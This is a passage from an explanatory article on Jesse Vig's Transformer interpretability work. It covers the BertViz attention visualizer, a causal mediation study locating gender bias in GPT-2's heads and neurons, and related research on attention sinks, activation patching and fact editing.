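# Jesse Vig's interpretability research: BertViz, gender bias in GPT-2, and attention in protein models

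## Attention in language models, and where Vig did this work

Jesse Vig is a machine-learning researcher best known for three projects on the inner workings of Transformers, the neural network design behind BERT, GPT-2 and today's language models. BertViz (2019) is a tool that visualizes attention, the mechanism through which a Transformer passes information from one word to another. A 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 altered parts of the model to find which ones carry the bias. A 2021 study of protein models compared attention with what biologists know about how proteins fold and function.

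### PARC and Salesforce

Vig did the first two projects at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California and the third at Salesforce Research, the AI laboratory of the software company Salesforce. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz in April 2019 and lists PARC as his address. Two papers from June 2019 list the same address for him. One is a revised account of BertViz, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, and the other is a companion paper, Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019).

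The confusion about where Vig did this work comes from the gender-bias paper. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* lists Vig at Salesforce Research because Vig had moved there by the time it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, but a footnote reads, "Work conducted while J.V. was at Palo Alto Research Center." The project was as much Harvard's as PARC's, since Vig shares first authorship with Sebastian Gehrmann and Yonatan Belinkov, who both worked on it at Harvard.

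Vig, Madani and four colleagues all listed Salesforce Research as their affiliation on the protein study, *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020). They published it at the ICLR conference in 2021.

Vig's later work at Salesforce turned mostly to automatic summarization. His page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists a tool for inspecting summaries (SummVis, 2021), a toolkit for testing language systems (Robustness Gym, 2021) and several papers on keeping summaries factually consistent with their sources. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024), a paper for a 2025 conference, Wan, Vig and colleagues found that language models summarize the beginning and end of a long input more faithfully than the middle.

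### What the models predict

A language model assigns probabilities to text it has not seen. GPT-2 does this from left to right. OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Given *The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy*, the model returns a probability for every possible continuation, and a good model puts most of the probability on *dog*. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one. Vig's 2019 papers use the smallest version, GPT-2 small.

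BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills gaps instead. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the positions in each training text at random and trained the model to predict the original word at each one. They replaced the word with a marker at 80% of these positions. Because the marker would not appear when people used the model, they put a random word at another 10% and left the original word at the remaining 10%. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 can use only the words to the left. In *The quick brown ___ jumps over the lazy dog*, for example, *jumps* and *dog* both help BERT predict the missing word.

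### Tokens, layers, heads and neurons

Both models process text as tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and represents rarer words by combining them. In a protein model, each token is one amino acid, and the vocabulary is tiny because only about 20 amino acids are common.

Inside the model, a list of numbers represents each token. The smaller of the two main BERT models uses 768 numbers per token and the larger uses 1,024. Each number in the list is a neuron. (BertViz also applies the word to the numbers in two shorter lists, the queries and keys described below.)

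A Transformer revises these lists in stages called layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The model adds the result of each step to the existing list, so information can pass through a layer without much change. By the last layer, the list for *bank* in a sentence about rivers should look quite different from its list in a sentence about loans.

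The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned settings. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. The larger BERT model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so, as Vig points out, a single input produces 384 separate attention patterns. A person can't read that many tables of numbers, which is the practical reason for a visualization tool that works at several levels of detail.

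Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer. Vig's GPT-2 studies count both from 0, so head 5-10 is the eleventh head of the sixth layer. The protein study counts from 1, so head 12-4 is the fourth head of the twelfth layer.

### How a head computes attention

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, which introduced the Transformer. An attention head uses each token's list of numbers to compute three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much information each token takes from each of the others, and the values contain that information.

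To find the attention weights from token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every available token (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). It divides each dot product by the square root of *d*, the length of the key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

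Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, $q_i$ is the query of token *i*, $k_j$ is the key of token *j*, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token *i* can attend to.

In a toy attention head with two-dimensional keys, the query is (1, 2) and the three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Key | Dot product with (1, 2) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
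|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.58 |

The exponentials add up to 14.48, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The token whose key best matches the query gets more than half the attention, but the others still get some. The arithmetic also shows how much each neuron contributes to a score. The dot product of 3 in the last row is 1 × 1 plus 2 × 1, so two thirds of it comes from the second number in the query. The most detailed of BertViz's three views draws these products.

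Without the division by √2, the weights would be more lopsided, at 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The difference is far larger in a real model because the keys are longer. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, where *d* is the length of each, so scores spread out as *d* grows. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax to where training barely adjusts the model. GPT-2 small has keys of length 64, so its heads divide by 8.

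GPT-2's left-to-right rule, which BERT lacks, also applies at this step. If the third key belongs to a token later in the sentence, GPT-2 sets that key's score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes 0, and the first two tokens get weights of 0.33 and 0.67.

The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a simplified case where the three values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 20, the output is 0.14 × 10 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.58 × 20, or about 13. The middle token received 28% of the attention but added nothing to the sum. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, mixes them and adds the result to the token's own list. A dozen or more layers do this in turn. A large attention weight therefore does not necessarily mean a large influence on the model's prediction.

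Attention weights are tempting to interpret because each one connects two identifiable tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, while most numbers in a neural network have no obvious meaning. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention might make models easier to interpret, since many heads seemed to follow the syntax or meaning of a sentence. Vig made the same case for BertViz in 2019, but granted that attention may be of limited use in explaining individual predictions, a use other researchers were already disputing.

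### Looking, correlating and intervening

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that an artificial network, unlike a brain, is open to observation and intervention. It is harder to know how much a finding can support. They arrange methods along a spectrum from correlational to causal, and Vig's three projects fall at different points on it.

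BertViz shows the attention weights that each head computes for a sentence the researcher enters. This is a good way to get ideas about what a head does, but it cannot show that a pattern holds for other inputs or that the model's output depends on it.

Correlating means comparing the model's internal values with some known property over many inputs. Vig and Belinkov took this step soon after BertViz, by measuring GPT-2 small's attention over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They found, for example, that nouns receive 43% of the attention in head 9-0, against an average of 21% over all heads. (They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which seems to serve as a default target when a head finds nothing relevant.)

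Their paper also shows that an attention head can score high on a measure of grammar without tracking grammar. They measured how often attention connects two words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. Head 4-11 scored highest, at 0.42, but it attends mostly to the previous token, and its attention hardly varies with the content of the sentence. Neighbouring words in their corpus have a 42% chance of standing in a grammatical relation, which is enough to produce the score.

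A common way to find correlations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's internal values. The researcher runs sentences through the model, saves the values at some layer, and trains the probe to predict, say, each word's part of speech from those values alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the values contain that information.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, discusses two problems with probes. The first is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels for the words and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scored 90% on real parts of speech and 75% on random labels (invented figures), memorization could account for much of the 90%. The second, more fundamental problem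 is that the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because the model plays no further part once the researcher has saved its values. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property was the same in all of the model's training examples, and so was useless for its task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's values.

Correlation can show that information is present inside a model, or that a head's attention aligns with a property more often than expected by chance, but it cannot show that the model relies on either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes "only to generate hypotheses" and then test those hypotheses by other means. All of the protein study's evidence is correlational, some of it from probes, and Vig, Madani and colleagues call their analyses "purely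 associative".

Intervening means changing a value inside the model and watching the output. The gender-bias study does this with neurons and attention heads, giving each the value it would have had if the input had mentioned a different gender. If the model's preference for *he* or *she* then shifts, that component affects the preference, and a coincidence in the data cannot explain the shift. An intervention can show that a component affects the output under the conditions of the test, but not that the component is the whole mechanism or that the same change would work on other inputs or in another model. Barez and colleagues insist that changing a behaviour by intervening is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

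Inspecting attention by eye can also suggest which heads to test by intervention. In 2019 Vig noticed a GPT-2 head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. The gender-bias study by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues later intervened on all 144 heads of the same model, and that head was among those with the largest effects.

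## BertViz: drawing attention at three levels of detail

For a 20-token sentence, each head in the larger BERT model computes 20 × 20 attention weights, and the model's 384 heads compute 153,600 in total. BertViz makes these weights easier to inspect with three views. The model view shows every head in miniature, the head view shows the heads of one layer in more detail, and the neuron view shows how a single head computes its weights.

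Vig based BertViz on an earlier tool by Llion Jones, a co-author of the original Transformer paper. Jones's 2017 tool overlaid the attention from several heads of a layer in different colours. It worked with translation models, in which one half of the network processes the source sentence and the other half generates the translation. BERT and GPT-2 each have only one of those halves, so Vig adapted Jones's design to them as the head view. He also added two new views, the model view and the neuron view.

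### The head view

The user enters a sentence and picks a layer. The head view shows the tokens in two identical columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. Each head has its own colour, and a heavier line means a larger attention weight. The user can switch heads on and off, or select one token to see only its lines. BERT can take two sentences at once, and a filter can then show only the attention from one to the other.

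Some patterns are obvious at a glance. In one GPT-2 head, every line runs to the previous token. Another head spreads its attention roughly evenly over all the earlier words. Vig also found heads that link opening and closing brackets, and others that link subjects and verbs.

Vig used the head view to examine a case of gender bias. He gave GPT-2 small the sentence *The doctor asked the nurse a question*, followed by either *She* or *He*. After *She*, the model continued with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about,'" which implies that *She* is the nurse. After *He*, it continued with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which makes *He* the doctor. One head showed a matching pattern, with strong attention from *She* to *nurse* and more attention from *He* to *doctor*. This evidence comes from only two short prompts, but the gender-bias study later tested this head by intervention.

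### The model view

The model view is a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head, so GPT-2 small fills a 12 × 12 grid. The words are too small to read in the thumbnails, but the shapes are clear. Horizontal stripes mean each token attends to itself, and a triangle means all the tokens attend to the first one. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it.

Vig illustrates this view with paraphrase detection, where a model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. A researcher may want to know which words BERT connects across the two sentences. Heads that make such connections have a cross-hatched thumbnail, which makes head 3-0 easy to spot in Vig's example. The researcher can then open that head in the head view.

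### The neuron view

The neuron view takes one head and one selected token, and lays out the calculation of that token's attention from left to right. In GPT-2 small, the query and each key appear as strips of 64 coloured cells, blue for positive numbers and orange for negative ones, with stronger colour for larger values. For the toy head in the previous section, the columns would contain these numbers:

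| Query | Key | Element-wise product | Dot product | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.14 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.28 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.58 |

The column of element-wise products shows which neurons make the tokens' scores differ. The third token scores 2 points more than the first, entirely because of the second neuron, since the first neuron adds 1 to both scores. A neuron that added the same amount to every score would not affect the attention weights, however bright its cells, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

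Vig tried this on a GPT-2 head whose attention decreases steadily with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, and at a few neurons the products shrank as the distance grew. He concluded that the head's attention depends little on the content of the text and that these few neurons produce most of the decrease. Similar queries alone wouldn't prove that content matters little, since the keys could still vary with it.

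Vig suggested that changing those neurons could make the attention fade more slowly for a scientific text and faster for a children's story. BertViz could not make such changes, and he left them for future work.

### Syntax by layer

All three views show one input at a time, but Vig and Belinkov also averaged attention over Wikipedia text to show how it changes from layer to layer. Heads that attend most to the same part of speech tend to be at similar depths. The five heads that attend most to determiners, such as *the*, are all in the first four layers, while the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

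Attention matches grammatical relations best in what they call the middle layers, especially layers 2 to 4, but it also spans the shortest distances there. The chance that two words stand in a grammatical relation falls from 42% for neighbours to 7% at five places apart and 2% at ten, so layers that attend to nearby words will score well for the same reason as head 4-11. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because other researchers had also found grammatical information in the middle layers using probes.

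Vig and Belinkov also searched 100,000 sentences for those with the strongest attention in each head. Head 11-2 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in *Marietta, Georgia*, presumably because the city's name helps GPT-2 predict the state. Head 5-1 attends to words in repeated phrases, often far back in the text. It resembles what researchers now call an induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen.

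### Null attention and attention sinks

On average, 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads over 97% did. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention. Vig had already noticed it in the model view, and in April 2019 he suggested giving models a dedicated null position so that researchers could tell this default attention apart from attention to the first word itself.

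Researchers now call a token in this role an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites Vig and Belinkov's null attention as an early example. It reports the same pattern in a far larger model, Llama 405B, where almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text.

The softmax accounts for at least part of this. A head's weights must sum to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. When it goes to a token with a small value, the head adds almost nothing to the model's running total. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time it attends to the opening marker, which has the smallest value of any token in their example.

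*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever the trigger is absent. An attention mechanism whose weights need not sum to 1 can do the task without a sink. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that a sink must appear in at least one layer, at some position.

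Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small, the same model Vig and Belinkov had measured. They fed it 40-token passages and recorded how much attention the later tokens paid to the first one, leaving out the first three layers and the last. The average was 0.563, and erasing the identity of the first token barely changed it (0.561). Replacing the numbers that encode the first position with those for the second cut it to 0.017. The sink therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on the word, which supports Vig and Belinkov's decision to leave this attention out of a study of grammar.

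OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have something close to the null position that Vig proposed. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains, GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the bottom of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(z_{i,j})}{e^{s} + \sum_m \exp(z_{i,m})}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the scaled dot product and $s$ is the learned number. With $s = 2$, the toy head's weights would fall from 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58 to 0.09, 0.19 and 0.38, and the remaining 0.34 would go to no token. Even with this extra term, GPT-OSS still has first-token sinks in the layers where heads can reach back to the start of the text, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). This may be because the term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add information the way it can use a real token.

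### Does attention explain predictions?

Two months before Vig's first BertViz paper, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights mostly fail to explain a model's output. They found that the weights often did not match gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. They also found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For example, suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive with most of its attention on *brilliant*. If it gives the same rating after an experimenter moves that attention to *by*, the original weights explain the rating poorly.

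Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the weights as independent of the rest of the model. A real model computes its weights from trained parameters and might never produce the substitutes. They also argued that finding a second set of weights doesn't rule out the first as an explanation, because there may be more than one explanation. One test they proposed instead was to transfer a trained model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If that network performs better with the transferred weights than with equal weights, the transferred weights contain information about which words matter.

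The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace's results are a serious problem for anyone who wants a single definitive account of what the model used, but less so for someone content with a plausible one. Their experiments also don't transfer directly to BertViz. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) notes that they used simple recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers BertViz displays. Transformers are, if anything, harder to explain through attention, because by the later layers each token's numbers already mix in information from other tokens.

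Naim and Asher (2024) continue the argument in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They contend that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong, and that a part of the attention matrix they call "efficient attention" has a causal role in predictions. This is a narrower claim than saying that the raw weights explain the output.

In BertViz's README, which Gitpedia's *BertViz* page reproduces, Vig warns that visualizing attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions". To explain predictions, he recommends saliency methods, which estimate how much each input token influences the output, and points users to the Language Interpretability Tool and Ecco.

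### BertViz today and its successors

BertViz is still popular. In April 2025, when its code had not changed for 20 months, it had 7,356 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By 1 June 2026 it had 8,073, according to Gitpedia.

The head and model views work with any standard Transformer, provided the user can get its attention weights. That rules out models that companies offer only as an online service. BertViz is slow on long inputs because the number of weights grows with the square of the length. At 10,000 tokens, a BERT-style head would have 100 million weights. To reduce the load, the README suggests displaying only some of the layers. The neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It uses the queries and keys, which the standard Hugging Face software doesn't return, so the tool includes modified versions of those three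 models.

Even where it works, the neuron view shows which numbers produce an attention score but not what they mean. The Anthropic study *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the same score into more meaningful parts. It rewrites each token's list of numbers as a sum of features, which are patterns that a separately trained network has learned to pick out and that researchers can often describe in a few words. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the token that attends and one from the token it attends to, plus terms for what the features leave out.

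The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, and it continued with *Sally*. The feature pairs indicated that the relevant heads attended to *Sally* partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Vig had no such test for the neurons in his distance example.

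The neuron view does have one advantage, because it shows the scores of all the tokens side by side, and attention depends on how those scores compare. Kamath and colleagues explain the score for one pair of tokens at a time, and still need to inspect the results by hand to see why a head did not attend elsewhere.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, address the problem of judging an attention head from a single input by displaying its behaviour across a large dataset. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a version of the tool covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Earlier work had linked one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku to measuring line length, but the head also connects the two tokens of a year such as *1776* and links the pieces of long words.

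Another of their examples shows that the tokens themselves may reveal little about why a head connects them. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from the *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast* to an apparently irrelevant *a*. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the attention to *a* fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

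## Causal mediation analysis: which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias

In BertViz, Vig could see a GPT-2 head connecting *She* to *nurse*, but not whether that connection affected the model's next words. To find out, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator.

Vig and his coauthors explain causal mediation analysis with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. To separate the two, a doctor would need to see the same patient with the drug but without the extra aspirin, and then with the extra aspirin but without the drug. Nobody can observe one patient under every combination,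 but researchers can run the same sentence through a language model as often as they like and set any internal value themselves.

### The bias measure and the three effects

After the prompt *The nurse said that*, the stereotypical next word is *she* and the anti-stereotypical one is *he*. The bias measure is the ratio of their probabilities:

$$y(x) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word} \mid x)}{p(\text{stereotypical word} \mid x)}$$

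Here $x$ is the prompt. A $y$ of 1 means the model has no preference, and a $y$ below 1 means it favours the stereotype. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, gives an example in which *he* has a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so $y$ is about 0.14. When *man* replaces *nurse*, the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rises to 13.1. For a stereotypically male profession such as *doctor*, the replacement is *woman*.

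Let $x'$ be the changed prompt and $z(x)$ the value that the mediator takes when the model processes $x$. The three effects are then:

$$\text{Total effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(x', z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(x', z(x))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(x, z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts. The total effect comes from changing the prompt and letting everything else change with it. The direct effect comes from changing the prompt but holding the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect comes from keeping the original prompt and giving only the mediator the value it takes under the changed prompt.

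For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The percentages give about 94 because the paper uses rounded ratios.) To illustrate the other two effects with invented numbers, suppose copying one neuron's value from the *man* run into the *nurse* run raises $y$ from 0.14 to 0.21. That neuron's indirect effect is 0.21 / 0.14 − 1, or 0.5. If the *man* prompt gave a $y$ of 12.6 with the same neuron held at its *nurse* value, the direct effect would be 12.6 / 0.14 − 1, or 89.

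The total effect of 92.6 mixes the stereotype about nurses with ordinary knowledge that *man* is a male word. A model without the stereotype would have a $y$ of 1 for the first prompt, but it should still prefer *he* after *The man said that*. If $y$ were again 13.1 there, the total effect would be 12.1. A NeurIPS reviewer raised a related complaint, that the paper neither defined bias nor connected it to the measured effect.

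### Five sizes of GPT-2

Vig and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, a smaller distilled version, and a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. To study neurons, they combined 17 templates, such as *The ___ said that* and *The ___ cried because*, with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They intervened only on the neurons that represent the profession word.

To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences from two existing tests of gender bias, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she*. The continuation *was caring* fits the nurse and *was screaming* fits the farmer, so $y$ is the probability of *was screaming* divided by that of *was caring*. They then changed *she* to *he*. These prompts are a cleaner test than the professions prompts, because the total effect would be about 0 if gender did not affect which person the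 model linked to the pronoun. To measure a head's indirect effect, the researchers kept *she* in the sentence but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with *he*.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winobias, unfiltered | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 0.066 | not given | 0.045 | 0.117 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.081 | 130.9 |
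| Small | 117 | 0.249 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.774 | 0.474 | 0.322 | 115.9 |
| Large | 774 | 0.751 | 0.427 | 0.364 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1.049 | 0.660 | 0.342 | 225.2 |

The total effects are tiny with random weights, so the bias comes from training. On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size, which the researchers attribute to larger models imitating their training text more closely. The headline Winobias averages are inflated, though, because for each model the researchers dropped the sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small, and the unfiltered effect for that model is less than half as large. Without the filter, the effect still tends to grow with model size.

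For the professions prompts, the total effect shows no steady trend with model size. It does differ widely between professions. In GPT-2 small, it is 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. Vig and his coauthors suggest that the female professions in their list are more strongly stereotyped. Across the five models, the size of the effect correlates moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

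### Ten heads out of 144

In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads has as much effect on Winobias as intervening on all 144. The researchers picked the heads one at a time, each time adding the one that increased the effect most, and the first six all came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the figure for all 144 is a net one.

The three heads with the largest indirect effects behave differently:

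- Head 5-8 attends to the words just after the stereotypical person.
- Head 5-10 attends directly to the stereotypical person, so to *nurse* from *she* and to *farmer* from *he*.
- Head 4-6 attends to the other person.

Vig had picked out head 5-10 by eye in 2019, and the intervention supports his guess that it was a source of bias. But head 5-8 has a larger effect, and a person looking for lines between *she* and *nurse* could easily overlook it.

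The heads mostly work independently. In every size of GPT-2, the sum of their separate effects is within about 11% of the effect of changing them all at once. The direct and indirect effects also add up to roughly the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a non-linear model like GPT-2.

### Neurons, and an effect built into the design

Gender bias is similarly concentrated among the neurons. Changing about 4% of them, or roughly 400 in GPT-2 small, has the same effect as changing all of them. Of this smaller group, 57% are in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer) or the first hidden layer.

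The importance of the early layers is partly a result of the experiment's design. The model gets the profession only from its embedding, so replacing the whole embedding of *nurse* with that of *man* is the same as typing *man*. The embedding layer as a whole must therefore carry the total effect, as it would for any word and any property, biased or not. The first hidden layer comes soon after, when the model has had little chance to move the information elsewhere.

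The design does not determine how the effect divides among individual neurons. When the researchers replaced professions with *person* and measured the probability of *they*, only about 30 of the 100 most important neurons in GPT-2 small were in the embeddings and first layer. The concentration in those layers in the main experiment is therefore a real finding about gendered words in GPT-2, but it may not extend to other models. None of the five other models in the extended study showed the same sharp drop after the embeddings, and Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for the difference.

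Unlike heads, neurons have a much larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects sum to 4.0, while the effect of all the neurons at once is 112.3. The authors call this synergy, but some of it may be arithmetic, because $y$ is a ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied $y$ by 1.5, their individual effects would sum to 5, yet together they would multiply it by almost 58, even without any interaction between them.

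### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted the paper for a spotlight presentation, but its four reviewers had reservations. One pointed out that mediation analysis normally rests on assumptions the paper had not stated, chiefly that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. The reviewer worried that the connections carrying information around each layer might violate this last assumption. Vig and his coauthors replied in the extended version that such assumptions matter when each patient receives only one treatment, whereas a researcher can run a trained model on the same sentence under any intervention. This is a good answer because the researcher sets the mediator's value, so no hidden factor can influence it. The reviewer raised their score after reading the authors' response and recommended acceptance.

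The objection to the templates is harder to answer. The prompts are short and simple, and a verb such as *cried* may carry its own gender stereotype. One reviewer asked what would happen with *The nurse cried when he started cooking dinner at home*. The published paper concedes that a limited set of templates cannot cover every kind of gender bias and that the results may not hold in other languages.

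Reviewers also criticized the treatment of gender as binary. The *they* experiment partly addresses this, but its results are hard to interpret because *they* was an unlikely continuation for every profession and could have referred to a group of people, as in *The accountant said that they need to pay taxes*. Vig and his coauthors acknowledge both problems.

A fourth concern was the amount of computation. GPT-2 small has 9,984 neurons at the profession word, counting the embeddings, so testing each one on all 2,873 prompts takes almost 29 million runs. There are also nearly 50 million pairs of neurons. Vig and his coauthors ranked the neurons by their individual effects and added them in sets of 96, which is feasible but can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

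### From mediation analysis to activation patching

Researchers had already changed neurons to see what they did. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, find examples from 2017 and 2018, and credit the gender-bias study with making the approach more widely popular. (Belinkov is an author of both.)

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) was the first follow-up, and it applied the method to grammar. Finlayson and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the gender study, credit Vig and colleagues with introducing the approach to language models. They changed a singular subject to a plural one, such as *author* to *authors*, and measured the model's preference between two forms of the verb. When the verb came straight after its subject, the neurons' indirect effects in GPT-2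 grew steadily towards the last layers. With even one adverb in between, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers. Finlayson and colleagues took this as evidence of two separate mechanisms. Unlike in the gender study, larger models did not have consistently larger effects, and the attention heads gave no clear results.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adapted the method to facts and called it causal tracing. They credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits this kind of problem. Their version uses three runs:

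1. The model processes *The Space Needle is in downtown*, which it should complete with *Seattle*, and the researchers save its internal values.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of *The Space Needle*, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved value, to see how much of the probability of *Seattle* returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's values at the last word of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward steps mattered more than attention at that word, and Meng and colleagues concluded that facts are stored in the feed-forward steps of the middle layers.

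Copying internal values from one run into another is now called activation patching. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, credit the technique to Vig and colleagues. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) credits both Vig's group and Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who developed a closely related method.

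### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward step. They used their tracing results to choose which layer to edit, and ROME worked well. Its success seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect at each layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with how well an edit at that layer worked, for each of 652 facts. If tracing shows where to edit, the two should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

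One plausible reason is that each layer adds to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information stored in another. Tracing may still correctly identify which values matter in an unedited model. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored there, and Hase and colleagues got good results from edits at almost every layer they tried.

The edits can also be shallow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME scored much lower when a fact was tested in reverse or with a synonym. Many individual facts also didn't show the pattern Meng and colleagues had found on average.

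### How reliable is the search?

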